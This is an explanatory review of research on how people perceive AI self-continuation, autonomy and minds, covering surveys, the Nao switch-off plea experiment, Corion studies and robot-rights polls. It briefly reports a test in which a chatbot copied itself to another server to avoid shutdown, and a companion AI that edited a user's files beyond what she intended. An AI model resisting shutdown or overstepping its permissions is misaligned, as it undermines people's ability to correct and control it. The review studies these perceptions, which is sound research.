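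Another possibility is that people saw continuing to function as part of doing a job. The statement "can act in order to meet its goals" also got high ratings, 3.21 and 3.62, from people who mostly denied that the AI had desires. If an AI can have goals without desires, it can presumably try to stay on to meet those goals without desiring to stay on. This would be close to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, although the ratings give no evidence that respondents had worked through it.

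People also use words like "wants" as a convenient way to predict what a machine will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it with Dennett's example of a chess program. It is often easier to guess the program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by working through its code. A player can talk this way without having any opinion about whether the program really wants something. People seem to adopt this stance readily. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* cites a range of studies in which people attributed goals and intentions to robots, and notes that doing so helps them make sense of unfamiliar behaviour.

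Some respondents may not have been thinking about the machine's own aims. A game that keeps sending reminders to come back could be said to seek continued use, but it is the company that wants this. Vuong and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI built to prolong its functioning for advertising purposes, and suggest that people should perhaps worry less about Skynet than about whoever controls it. A few people may have read "continued functioning" as little more than reliability, like that of a car that still runs after 200,000 miles.

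The other ratings somewhat support the readings that involve action rather than feeling. Shank and Gott divided their 16 statements into seven about the capacity to act and nine about the capacity to feel, and the order of their list suggests that they counted continued functioning among the nine. But its average rating in April, 2.94, was much closer to the average for the seven statements about acting (2.71) than to the average for the other eight about feeling (1.79).

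Later studies also found that people separate these capacities in AI. In a study reported by the Sentience Institute (2025), a research organisation, 975 people rated 26 entities, including AIs. On average, they saw AIs as having low to moderate agency, between inanimate objects and ants, and little capacity for experience. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) likewise distinguishes beliefs about an AI's experience, such as its emotions, from beliefs about its intelligence, such as its ability to plan.

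Still, averages don't show what each respondent meant. One person who chose 4 might have been thinking of a battery warning, and another of a robot afraid to die. A follow-up question asking what the AI did to prompt the rating would have shown this difference.

### The reanalysis

Vuong and colleagues combined the two surveys into one set of 266 people and used three of the answers, which they call Mind, Continue and Familiar. Mind is the rating for "has a mind of its own", and Continue is the rating for "seeks continued functioning". Familiar is the answer to "How familiar are you with personally interacting with Artificial Agents?" A higher Familiar score means less familiarity, since 1 means extremely familiar and 5 means not familiar at all.

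Their model treats each person's Mind rating as scattered around a predicted value $\mu$, which for person $i$ is

$$\mu_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Continue}_i+\beta_2\,(\text{Familiar}_i\times\text{Continue}_i).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting level, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how steeply the prediction rises with the Continue rating. The product in the last term, called an interaction, allows this rise to be steeper for some people than for others, depending on their familiarity with AI.

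Vuong and colleagues estimated the three numbers using Bayesian statistics. This method starts with a prior, which is a description of how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the data, and then updates it with the answers. In their main analysis, the prior was so vague that the estimates depended almost entirely on the data. The estimates were $\beta_0=1.12$, $\beta_1=0.58$ and $\beta_2=-0.06$.

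Each extra point on Continue therefore goes with an increase in Mind of

$$0.58-0.06\times\text{Familiar}.$$

The link is 0.52 for the people most familiar with AI, whose Familiar score is 1, and 0.28 for the least familiar, whose score is 5. Because the Familiar scale is coded backwards, the minus sign means that the link is stronger among people who know AI better.

Putting the lowest and highest Continue ratings into the equation gives these predictions for Mind.

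| | Completely disagrees that the AI seeks continued functioning (1) | Completely agrees (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most familiar with AI | 1.12 + 0.52 × 1 = 1.64 | 1.12 + 0.52 × 5 = 3.72 |
| Least familiar with AI | 1.12 + 0.28 × 1 = 1.40 | 1.12 + 0.28 × 5 = 2.52 |

The difference across the top row is large, at more than two points on a five-point scale. But the bottom right figure is below 3, so on this model, someone with little experience of AI who completely agrees that it seeks to keep functioning would still lean towards denying that it has a mind of its own. They would deny it less strongly than someone equally inexperienced who disagrees that AI seeks to keep functioning.

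Vuong and colleagues repeated the analysis with two stronger priors, one representing a sceptic who expects no effect and the other a believer who expects a modest positive effect. With the sceptic's prior, the slope is 0.44 for people with the most familiarity and 0.28 for those with the least. With the believer's, the slopes are 0.47 and 0.31. The positive link between the two ratings therefore hardly depends on the prior, but the gap between the most and least familiar groups shrinks by a third, from 0.24 in the original analysis to 0.16 with either prior.

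### Does one belief lead to the other?

Vuong and colleagues suggest that the link arises because people have almost no direct evidence about whether a machine can think for itself, so they compare it with things they know. Every living thing they know tries to survive, so a machine that appears to do the same seems more like a creature with a mind.

This is plausible, and it resembles biological theories that treat self-maintenance as the beginning of cognition. But the surveys measured each person only once, so they cannot show which belief came first. A person might first believe that the AI has a mind and then infer that it wants to keep going, as most beings with minds do. If the researchers had reversed their equation and used Mind to predict Continue, they would almost certainly have found a positive link too.

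It is also possible that neither belief causes the other. Each respondent rated a different AI, and the AIs varied widely. Someone who wrote about a humanoid robot that held a conversation would probably give higher ratings on nearly every statement, including these two, than someone who wrote about an automated phone menu, because the robot was more impressive. The model has no term for the kind of AI each person described.

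People's answering habits could have a similar effect. Both ratings come from the same set of 16 statements, and agreeing with any of them credits the AI with more of a mind. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, while others cautiously give low ratings to everything. Either habit would push a person's two ratings in the same direction. The published analysis does not test whether Continue predicts Mind any better than the other 14 statements do. If "can reason" or "has a personality" predicted it just as well, there would be little reason to think that people regard self-continuation as a special sign of a mind.

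Combining two surveys with different prompts is a further complication, since the July respondents gave higher average ratings on both statements, by 0.35 for Continue and 0.27 for Mind. These gaps are small compared with the spread of answers within each survey, so combining the surveys matters very little by itself. If the two ratings had been unrelated within each survey, combining the surveys would have created a slope of only about 0.01. The choice of prompt could matter more. People who chose to write about an AI expressing its own desires may well have been inclined to rate both statements highly, and the model adjusts for neither the prompt nor the survey.

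The wording of the Mind statement is also ambiguous. People say that a supermarket trolley "has a mind of its own" when it won't roll straight. In April, 63 of the 159 respondents had chosen to write about an AI doing something unexpected or surprising, and some of them may have agreed with the statement only in this figurative sense. The link would then be between two loose descriptions of a machine that is hard to control, and would have little to do with minds.

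### Does familiarity strengthen the link?

The claim about familiarity is less well supported than the claim about the basic link. Vuong and colleagues take it to mean that people's beliefs about AI reinforce one another as they interact with AI more. But they did not follow anyone over time. People who use AI a lot may differ from other people in age, job or enthusiasm for technology, and may have held different beliefs before they started using it.

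Another problem is that the equation includes familiarity only multiplied by Continue. A model with an interaction normally also includes each variable separately. Without a separate term for familiarity, the equation cannot represent the possibility that people who know AI well give higher Mind ratings whatever they think about its efforts to continue.

The equation can be pictured as a graph with a line for each level of familiarity, with Continue along the bottom and Mind up the side. All the lines must start from the same point, a Mind rating of 1.12 where Continue would be 0, one point below the bottom of the scale. Suppose that the true lines are parallel, and that the most familiar people rate Mind 0.9 of a point higher than the least familiar, with the other levels evenly spaced in between. The model cannot fit separate parallel lines, so it fits steeper lines for more familiar people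 instead. Given the averages and spreads in these surveys, and assuming that familiarity is unrelated to the Continue rating, the estimate of $\beta_2$ would be about −0.06. This matches the published figure, even though familiarity does not strengthen the link between Continue and Mind in this example.

We don't know whether this happened. Vuong and colleagues kept the model small because simple models often predict well, and they report that it passed a diagnostic check. The check is for individual respondents with too much influence on the results, and a model that lacks an important term can pass it easily. Changing the prior doesn't reveal a missing term either, since all three versions use the same equation. The data and code are public, so anyone could test this by adding the missing term.

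A more recent study suggests that the simple possibility is realistic. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025), 123 adults in South Korea read passages written by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's chatbot model, and at the end rated how likely it was that the model had subjective consciousness. Ratings were higher among people who knew more about such models (correlation 0.34) and among those who used chatbots more often (0.31). The question and country differed from those of the American surveys, which were done seven years earlier, but this is the kind of general difference between familiar and unfamiliar people that the earlier equation leaves out.

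Vuong and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They note that their data came from 2018 although AI was changing quickly, that their sample was fairly small, and that they did not examine cultural differences. They argue that the age of the data matters less than it seems, because they studied how the human mind handles information about non-human things, and this changes more slowly than technology does.

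That argument is only partly convincing. The general habit of comparing machines with living things may well be stable, but the machines have changed. The 2018 respondents wrote about examples such as smart assistants and game characters, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Few of them can have used a machine that could discuss its own shutdown in fluent English. Today's chatbots could strengthen the link by producing what looks like a real plea to continue, or weaken it if people learn that chatbots will produce such pleas on request.

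### Pleas, damage and shutdown

A direct test would show people two versions of an AI that differ only in whether it tries to keep itself running, then ask whether each has a mind. No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this, or to have asked a broad sample whether AI wants to continue functioning. Pauketat and colleagues varied an AI's autonomy and sentience in their experiments, but not its desire to keep existing. Some other experiments come closer to a direct test.

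The most similar study is from the same year as the surveys. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each person worked with the robot to plan a week and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter, who was secretly controlling the robot from another room, then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half the participants, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

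Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who heard the plea and switched the robot off took about twice as long to do so as those who had not heard it. When asked why, eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will.

The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. The plea changed what people did, and some of them talked about the robot as though it had feelings and a will. But the robot expressed both fear and a wish to stay on, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A robot that calmly asked to finish its task might have had less effect. Horstmann and colleagues think the plea made the robot seem autonomous, but they inferred this from people's behaviour. They had participants rate how alive,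 human and likeable the robot seemed, but used only the likeability ratings in their analysis.

Surprise may also explain part of the hesitation. People hesitated longest when the robot had been cold and businesslike until its plea, and much less when it had been chatty and personal. If they hesitated because they saw a mind in the robot, one might have expected them to hesitate longer with the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's plea clashed with people's earlier impression of it and took longer to make sense of. Despite the robot's protests, 30 of the 43 people tried to switch it off.

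Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested something milder, the extent to which an artificial being tries to avoid being damaged. They showed 1,163 people in the United States pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. Each description listed seven features, drawn at random for each person from a set of 11 that included avoiding damage, and the levels of those features also varied at random.

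People were 12.2 percentage points more likely to choose a being that tried to avoid damage "to a great extent" than one that did not try at all. This was one of the weaker effects. Expressing emotions added 22.1 points and acting on moral judgments added 23.7, while behaving autonomously added 10.6. Because the other features varied at random, the 12.2 points reflect the effect of trying to avoid damage, separate from how emotional or clever the being is.

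However, avoiding damage isn't the same as seeking to continue functioning. A robot could protect its paintwork but not resist being switched off for good. The question was also about harm, not minds. Ladak and colleagues deliberately described all the features as behaviour, because some people think no AI could ever have feelings. Participants may have inferred a mind from the behaviour, but the experiment did not record whether they did.

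Kang and colleagues measured something close to perceived mind by having people rate how conscious the chatbot seemed in each of 99 passages. Researchers had scored the passages for eight features, none of which was a wish to continue existing. Ratings tended to be higher when the chatbot reflected on its own inner states or expressed emotions, and lower when it displayed a lot of knowledge. A chatbot that says it hopes to go on existing would probably score high on both self-reflection and emotion, so if people found it conscious, either could be the reason.

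The idea of an AI that resists shutdown has become much more familiar. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed a test where a chatbot copied itself to another server. Hinton interpreted this to mean that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The article objects that the testers had told the chatbot that nothing mattered except achieving its goal. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that researchers have discussed such behaviour in much the same terms as the article.

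Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults published by the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, asked when AI would be able to do various things, including act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of the respondents chose "already can", which the pollsters counted as the correct answer. This is useful evidence about what people think AI can do, but not about why they think it would do so, since Hinton and the writer who disputes his interpretation could both have answered "already can".

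## What do people mean by an autonomous AI, and how do they react to one?

Researchers have tested how people react to an AI's autonomy more directly than how they react to its self-continuation. In the largest set of experiments, people who read about an autonomous AI thought it had much more of a mind than did people who read about an AI with no autonomy, were somewhat more willing to give AIs moral consideration, and were slightly more likely to see AIs as harmful. But the autonomy in these experiments was closer to self-government than to running without supervision.

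### What people put under the word

Before their main experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In one pilot, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.

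Another 100 people ranked capacities that might belong under each word. For autonomy, the main ones were free will, independence from others, self-control, changing one's goals and making one's own choices. For sentience, people favoured the capacity for feelings such as pain, pleasure and moods, but they also included self-awareness, human-like intelligence, life and free will. The remaining 150 people tested draft descriptions for the experiments.

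Engineers mean something much less demanding by autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* includes a classification in which a system that performs a single automated task already has a restricted form of autonomy. A spam filter would probably qualify, though hardly anyone would say it has free will.

The rankings give limited support to Johnson and Verdicchio's suspicion that non-experts who hear that a machine has autonomy imagine it has free will. Participants in the pilots were asked about the words in general, not about machines, so someone who ranked free will highly might still call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous and mean only that it cleans the floor by itself.

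The overlap between the two lists also makes experiments harder to design, because changing a description to affect one belief could affect both. If free will is part of both autonomy and sentience, telling people that an AI can feel may also lead them to assume that it makes its own choices.

### Four experiments with Corion

The experiments had 2,702 participants in total, all American adults. Each person read that Corion was a new smart assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, half of the 254 participants, chosen at random, then read seven statements and a short example describing Corion as autonomous. In the example, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room and reads about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations.

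The other half read that Corion could never turn itself on and did not act independently. When the same breeze cooled the room, Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation.

Everyone then read the same story about Corion's day at work, in which the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime after its colleagues have stopped. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much Corion had various capacities. They also rated, from 1 to 7, statements about robots and AIs in general, which covered treating them well and fairly, the harm they might do, and bans on some kinds of advanced AI.

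Experiment 2, with 256 participants, used the same design but described Corion as either sentient or not sentient. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed mildly content for a long time. Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 participants, combined the descriptions, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 3 presented the information under the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", and Experiment 4 removed the labels in case they prompted people to draw on ideas they already had.

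The autonomy description had its intended effect. In Experiment 1, people who read it rated Corion's autonomy at 74.74 on average, against 11.58 for those who read the opposite description. Cohen's *d* allows this effect to be compared with effects on the 1 to 7 ratings. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The table gives *d* for each reaction, with approximate values for Experiments 3 and 4 calculated from the published test statistics. Values in italics were not statistically significant, which means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced them.

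| Reaction | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has autonomy | 3.20 | 3.32 | 2.55 | 1.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Corion has sentience | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 2.55 |
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| People should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | *0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
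| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | *0.14* | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AIs are harmful | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | *under 0.1* | *under 0.1* |
| Support for bans | *0.12* | *under 0.1* | *under 0.1* | 0.30 | −0.15 | *under 0.1* |

### An autonomous machine seems to have a mind

In Experiment 1, reading about autonomy raised the average rating of Corion's mind by about 28 points out of 100. It also raised the rating of Corion's sentience by about 30 points, although the description didn't mention feelings. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which autonomy instead made machines seem more competent but less warm and less able to feel pain or pleasure.

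People may have inferred sentience from Corion's autonomy simply because they hadn't been told whether it could feel. When people in Experiments 3 and 4 were told, the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 standard deviations to about a quarter of one. Similarly, sentience alone raised Corion's perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations in Experiment 2, but by less than half a standard deviation once people knew how autonomous Corion was. So people readily infer either capacity from the other, but mostly stop doing so when they are told about both.

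Sentience affected the mind ratings much more than autonomy did, partly because of what the questionnaire asked. The mind scale averages six items, some about thinking and some about emotion, such as "having feelings". A person who has just read that Corion feels intense pleasure will naturally score it higher on items like this. Mind and sentience scores had correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 in all four experiments, so the two scales were measuring much the same thing.

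The autonomy description also made people more willing to treat AIs with respect and fairness. This agrees with the choice experiment by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in which people judged it more wrong to harm an artificial being if it behaved autonomously. In Experiment 4, people gave AIs the least moral consideration when Corion had neither capacity. Either capacity alone raised moral consideration, and having both made little further difference.

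The overtime story might have contributed to this. Every group read it, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. But making an assistant work late seems more unfair if the assistant would rather be reading about the wind. A story in which Corion ignored its boss might have produced less sympathy.

### Is an autonomous AI more threatening?

The autonomy description made people see AIs as more harmful in all three experiments that used it. This is one of the more consistent results in the study, but the effect is small. In Experiment 1, it was about half a point on the seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who read about autonomy would give a higher harm rating than a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the description had no effect. In Experiment 4, this falls to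 about 53 per cent, and the description accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in harm ratings.

One reason to expect a small effect is that the harm questions were about robots and AIs in general, so one paragraph about an invented assistant had to change opinions that people had formed from years of news and films. Another is that Corion uses its freedom to study the weather, so someone could easily believe that it is fully autonomous and poses no danger.

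Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. Experiments 3 and 4 support this, but in Experiment 2 sentience raised harm ratings by about as much as autonomy had in Experiment 1. They suggest that people who read only that Corion could feel also assumed it was autonomous, and that the assumed autonomy alarmed them. This is plausible, and some exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 support it. But it may not be the whole explanation, because the sentience description raised perceived autonomy by 37 points and the autonomy description by 63, yet the two had almost the same effect on harm ratings. Pauketat and colleagues also mention that the release of ChatGPT may have changed people's reactions by Experiment 3.

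Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the experiments. But the ban items covered other kinds of technology, so a participant who came to want strict limits on self-directed assistants had no obvious way to say so. Describing the AI as sentient increased support for bans in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. These results are harder to explain, because one of the ban items was directly about sentience.

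### What the pooled figures combine

Pauketat and colleagues also pooled 42 effects from the four experiments. The average effect was 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience, so they conclude that sentience changes people's reactions more than autonomy does.

Neither average describes a typical reaction, because the 42 effects include both the tests of whether people had taken in the description, where *d* was usually around 3, and support for bans, where it was often close to zero. In Experiment 1, the seven effects of autonomy average 1.02, but the four that concern moral consideration, harm and bans average 0.29. In Experiment 2, the effects of sentience on the same four measures average 0.28. So in these two experiments, sentience had larger effects than autonomy on what people believed about Corion's capacities, but not on how they thought people should treat or restrict AI.

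Sentience remained ahead of autonomy when Pauketat and colleagues left out the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience, but that analysis still included the mind ratings, which overlap heavily with sentience. Sentience had a clearer advantage on one moral question in Experiment 3, where it raised support for treating AIs well by 0.41, compared with 0.22 for autonomy.

### Which part of autonomy do people react to?

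The autonomous Corion switches itself on, acts independently and changes its own goal, so the experiments cannot show which of these abilities caused the difference in people's reactions. People might find it creepy if an assistant turns itself on at night but not mind if it picks its own reading. Testing the abilities separately would take eight versions of the description, one for each combination, and none of them would mention Corion resisting a shutdown or copying itself.

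An experiment about blame comes closer to separating operational autonomy from self-government. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people in Britain and the United States read about an AI that stole money by hacking into accounts at a fictional bank. In one version, a user told the AI to make money by hacking the bank. In another, the user asked the AI only to make money quickly, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. In the last version, the user talked about his political ambitions, and the AI decided for itself that money would give it more influence and hacked the bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user were to blame.

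| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the method | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but choosing the goal as well did not increase blame further. This is surprising if people care most about self-government, since only the AI that chose its goal was pursuing an aim of its own. The result is also hard to reconcile with the pilot rankings, where people ranked changing one's goals as one of the more central features of autonomy.

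Each group had only about 54 people, so the study could have missed a real difference of around 10 points between the last two versions. Autonomy also doesn't explain the whole increase from 47 to 74, because the user in the first version ordered a crime, which gave participants an obvious person to blame instead of the AI. Blaming an AI for a past theft is also different from fearing what it might do next.

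In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI told a man to make money quickly, and he decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human even when it acts on its own initiative. Their earliest experiment used only the version where the AI chooses the method. In that experiment, a fifth of the explanations people gave for their ratings mentioned autonomy, and about a quarter mentioned intention or whether someone could have foreseen the result.

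People who build their own AI agents can be more specific about what makes them autonomous. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions. Nine of the women regarded their companion as a romantic partner. The companions could remember past conversations, use tools and wake up on a schedule. One woman had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked through the school's website without being asked, which she found very moving.

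She knew she had programmed the wake-up herself, but she said of the search that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". She saw autonomy in the choice of what to do next, not in switching on. Feng, Xiao and Shen also examined the code of 12 open-source projects and found a similar division: ordinary code creates an opportunity to act, and the AI model then selects what to do.

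The accounts of ten women with strong attachments to their AI companions show that someone can have technical knowledge and still see a machine as autonomous. One participant said that autonomy gave her companion something more like an independent personality, while accepting that the personality might be simulated. Such a small and strongly attached group doesn't represent the public.

### Robots that can disobey

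In an older experiment, the reaction to autonomy was easier to recognise as fear. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

People who believed the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety ("realistic threats") and to what makes humans distinctive ("identity threats"). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Statistically, both types of threat helped to explain these reactions, and realistic threats often explained more. But the experiment varied only whether people believed the robots were autonomous, so some viewers may have disliked the robots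 first and then agreed that they were dangerous.

The opposition to research contrasts with the Corion experiments, where autonomy did not increase support for bans. One likely reason is that Złotowski and colleagues asked about research on the kind of machine people had just watched, while the Corion bans were about other technologies. The descriptions also differed. A robot that can disregard commands may be dangerous because nobody can stop it, whereas Corion never disobeys anyone. The robot experiment therefore cannot separate a reaction to autonomy from a reaction to disobedience. A cleaning robot that works all day without instructions but stops when its owner tells it to would have operational autonomy, yet it might not bother the same viewers.

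### Mixed reactions

The Corion descriptions made people see AIs as both more harmful and more deserving of consideration. These reactions are compatible, just as people can think that a bear is dangerous and also that it would be wrong to mistreat it. A single question about whether someone feels positive or negative towards autonomous AI would not measure the two reactions separately.

Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, tested directly for mixed feelings. They gave 163 German university students a description of a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy, and expected higher autonomy to lead to both more positive and more negative thoughts. The results only partly supported this. Students who read about the more autonomous robot said they felt more conflicted about it, but they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how conflicted they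 felt was also no longer statistically significant in an analysis with further controls.

People can also become suspicious of an autonomous machine when it is too generous. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025), 881 Americans read about buying a car from either a salesman or a Nao robot. They imagined more phantom costs, the hidden drawbacks people suspect when an offer seems too good to be true, when an autonomous agent made an unreasonably generous offer. A buyer who suspects a catch presumably thinks that either the robot or the dealership stands to gain from it, so it helps that the researchers asked about trust in the robot and trust in the manager separately.

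The women Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed wanted their companions to be more independent, but they still set limits. One went to considerable trouble to set up email so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another deleted much of the text telling her companion how to behave because it had complained that the instructions were too controlling. A third let hers act freely in most things but insisted on approving every purchase. After a fourth found that her companion had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, she let it read her files but not edit them.

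## Do people think an AI should be allowed to continue, copy itself and decide for itself?

The women who built AI companions each decided what their own companion could do. Researchers have also asked people what rights robots and AI systems in general should have. In the survey that most directly covers continuing, copying and deciding, most people were willing to let robots have energy and updates, but on average they leaned against a group of rights that includes the right to copy themselves, make their own decisions and be protected from permanent termination.

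People can allow an AI to copy itself without believing it has a right to do so. A company, for example, might let a program copy itself when demand is high. Someone who opposes a right to copy may therefore not object to the copying itself.

### Rewriting human rights for robots

De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks took most of the 20 rights in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* from declarations of human and animal rights. They added the right to enter into contracts, which corporations have, and a right suited to robots, to store and process the data they collect. They also tried to avoid biological words, so food became energy, health became updates and maintenance, and the right of animals to reproduce became a right to "copy and duplicate".

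The right to life was harder to adapt for robots. De Graaf and colleagues turned the human right to life into a right of robots to shape their own biography, following the philosopher Carl Wellman, who held that a life is a biographical concept, not a biological one. They changed animals' protection from being killed into a right "not to be terminated indefinitely". The word "indefinitely" addresses the objection that cutting a robot's power cannot be murder, because its personality resumes when the power comes back. Someone could therefore support this right and still switch a robot off every night.

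The final sample of 439 people consisted of 200 Americans, who answered in April 2020, and 97 people from Europe and 142 from Asia, who answered in May 2021. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they opposed or favoured each right. When asked what robots look like, about 61 per cent chose a humanlike picture. This may have affected their views on copying, because a humanoid robot has to build another body to duplicate itself, while a chatbot only needs more computers.

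### Which rights go together?

De Graaf and colleagues used factor analysis to find which rights tended to appeal to the same people. Thirteen rights, including voting, owning property and freedom of expression, formed a group the researchers call sociopolitical rights. Six others formed a group they call robot rights, which mostly concern what a robot needs to work. They left out the pursuit of happiness because it was related about equally to both groups.

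The table shows the loadings of the rights closest to self-continuation, self-replication and autonomy, with a few others for comparison. A loading shows how closely people's answers about a right follow one of the two underlying attitudes when the other is held constant. A loading near 0 means almost no connection.

| Robots should have the right to… | Based on | Sociopolitical | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
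| vote for public officials | Voting | 0.985 | −0.229 |
| **copy and duplicate themselves** | Reproduction (animals) | 0.642 | −0.007 |
| **make decisions for themselves** | Self-determination | 0.598 | 0.278 |
| **not be terminated indefinitely** | Not being killed (animals) | 0.564 | 0.250 |
| shape and form their own biography | Life | 0.560 | 0.290 |
| evolve and develop new capabilities | Education | 0.209 | 0.605 |
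| not be abused | Not being tortured | 0.077 | 0.713 |
| **access energy** | Food | −0.004 | 0.765 |
| **receive updates and maintenance** | Health | −0.138 | 0.871 |

Copying clearly belongs with the political freedoms. Self-decision and protection from termination do too, though each is also weakly connected to the technical group.

The rights that would help a robot continue are therefore split between the two groups. Ownership might explain this, because energy and updates keep a robot useful to its owner, while protection from termination would stop the owner from scrapping it. De Graaf and colleagues suggest something similar about the right not to be abused, which people may have understood as a rule against damaging someone else's property. But the right to a fair trial, which a robot doesn't need in order to work, also fell into the technical group.

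Another possible explanation is that energy and updates form a group mainly because few people object to either. Factor analysis can group questions partly because they get similar levels of agreement, even if their content has little in common.

Copying and voting could be connected more directly. De Graaf and colleagues remark that robots' political rights might have very different consequences if robots could also copy themselves. A robot with the rights to vote and to copy itself could keep making new voters as long as it had the materials. Someone who thought of this might oppose copying only because of its effect on elections.

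The two groups are not sharply separate. One dimension accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in the answers, and adding a second raises this only to 64 per cent. People differed mostly in how willing they were to give robots rights of any kind. An earlier analysis of the American participants alone found nearly the same two groups, but this is weak confirmation because those 200 people make up almost half of the later sample.

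### How much support is there?

On average, participants rated the technical group at 5.02 and the sociopolitical group at 3.47, where 4 is neutral. De Graaf and colleagues published averages for the groups but not for each right, so we don't know how many people favoured a right to copy or a right not to be terminated. The group average is little help, because one right among 13 hardly affects it. The other 12 rights would have averaged about 3.6 if copying had averaged 2, and about 3.3 if it had averaged 5.

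De Graaf and colleagues also write that about 80 per cent of people agree that robots should receive updates, have access to energy, process the data they collect and not suffer abuse. This figure may come from sorting participants by their overall attitudes, where the two more favourable groups made up 79 per cent of the sample, rather than from counting the people who favoured each right.

Even if the 80 per cent figure is accurate, it probably overstates support for rights in the usual sense. De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have read some of the statements as operational requirements. For example, "Robots should have the right to access energy" can easily be read as saying that robots need charging, just as phones do.

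### Three kinds of respondent

The sorting used cluster analysis, a method that puts people with similar answers together. It produced three groups.

| | Cognitive-affective view | Cognitive but open-minded view | Mechanical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 99 | 245 | 93 |
| Support for robot rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Support for sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |
| Belief that robots will think | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
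| Belief that robots will have emotions | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |

Only the first group, fewer than a quarter of participants, favoured the sociopolitical rights on average. The largest group would give robots energy and updates but leaned against the sociopolitical rights. Within that group, people who expected robots to have more of an emotional life were more willing to grant these rights, and this expectation explained 19 per cent of the variation in willingness. People with a mechanical view of robots leaned against even the technical rights, although they agreed that robots would be able to move around, talk and learn.

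Because the method groups people by their answers, the groups' demographic make-up is more informative than the differences in their answers. Americans were more common than expected in the first group, people from Asia in the second, and Europeans and people aged 55 and over in the third. De Graaf and colleagues think it would be premature to explain this by culture. Another reason for caution is that the Americans answered a year before everyone else and the participants from Asia came from a different recruitment website.

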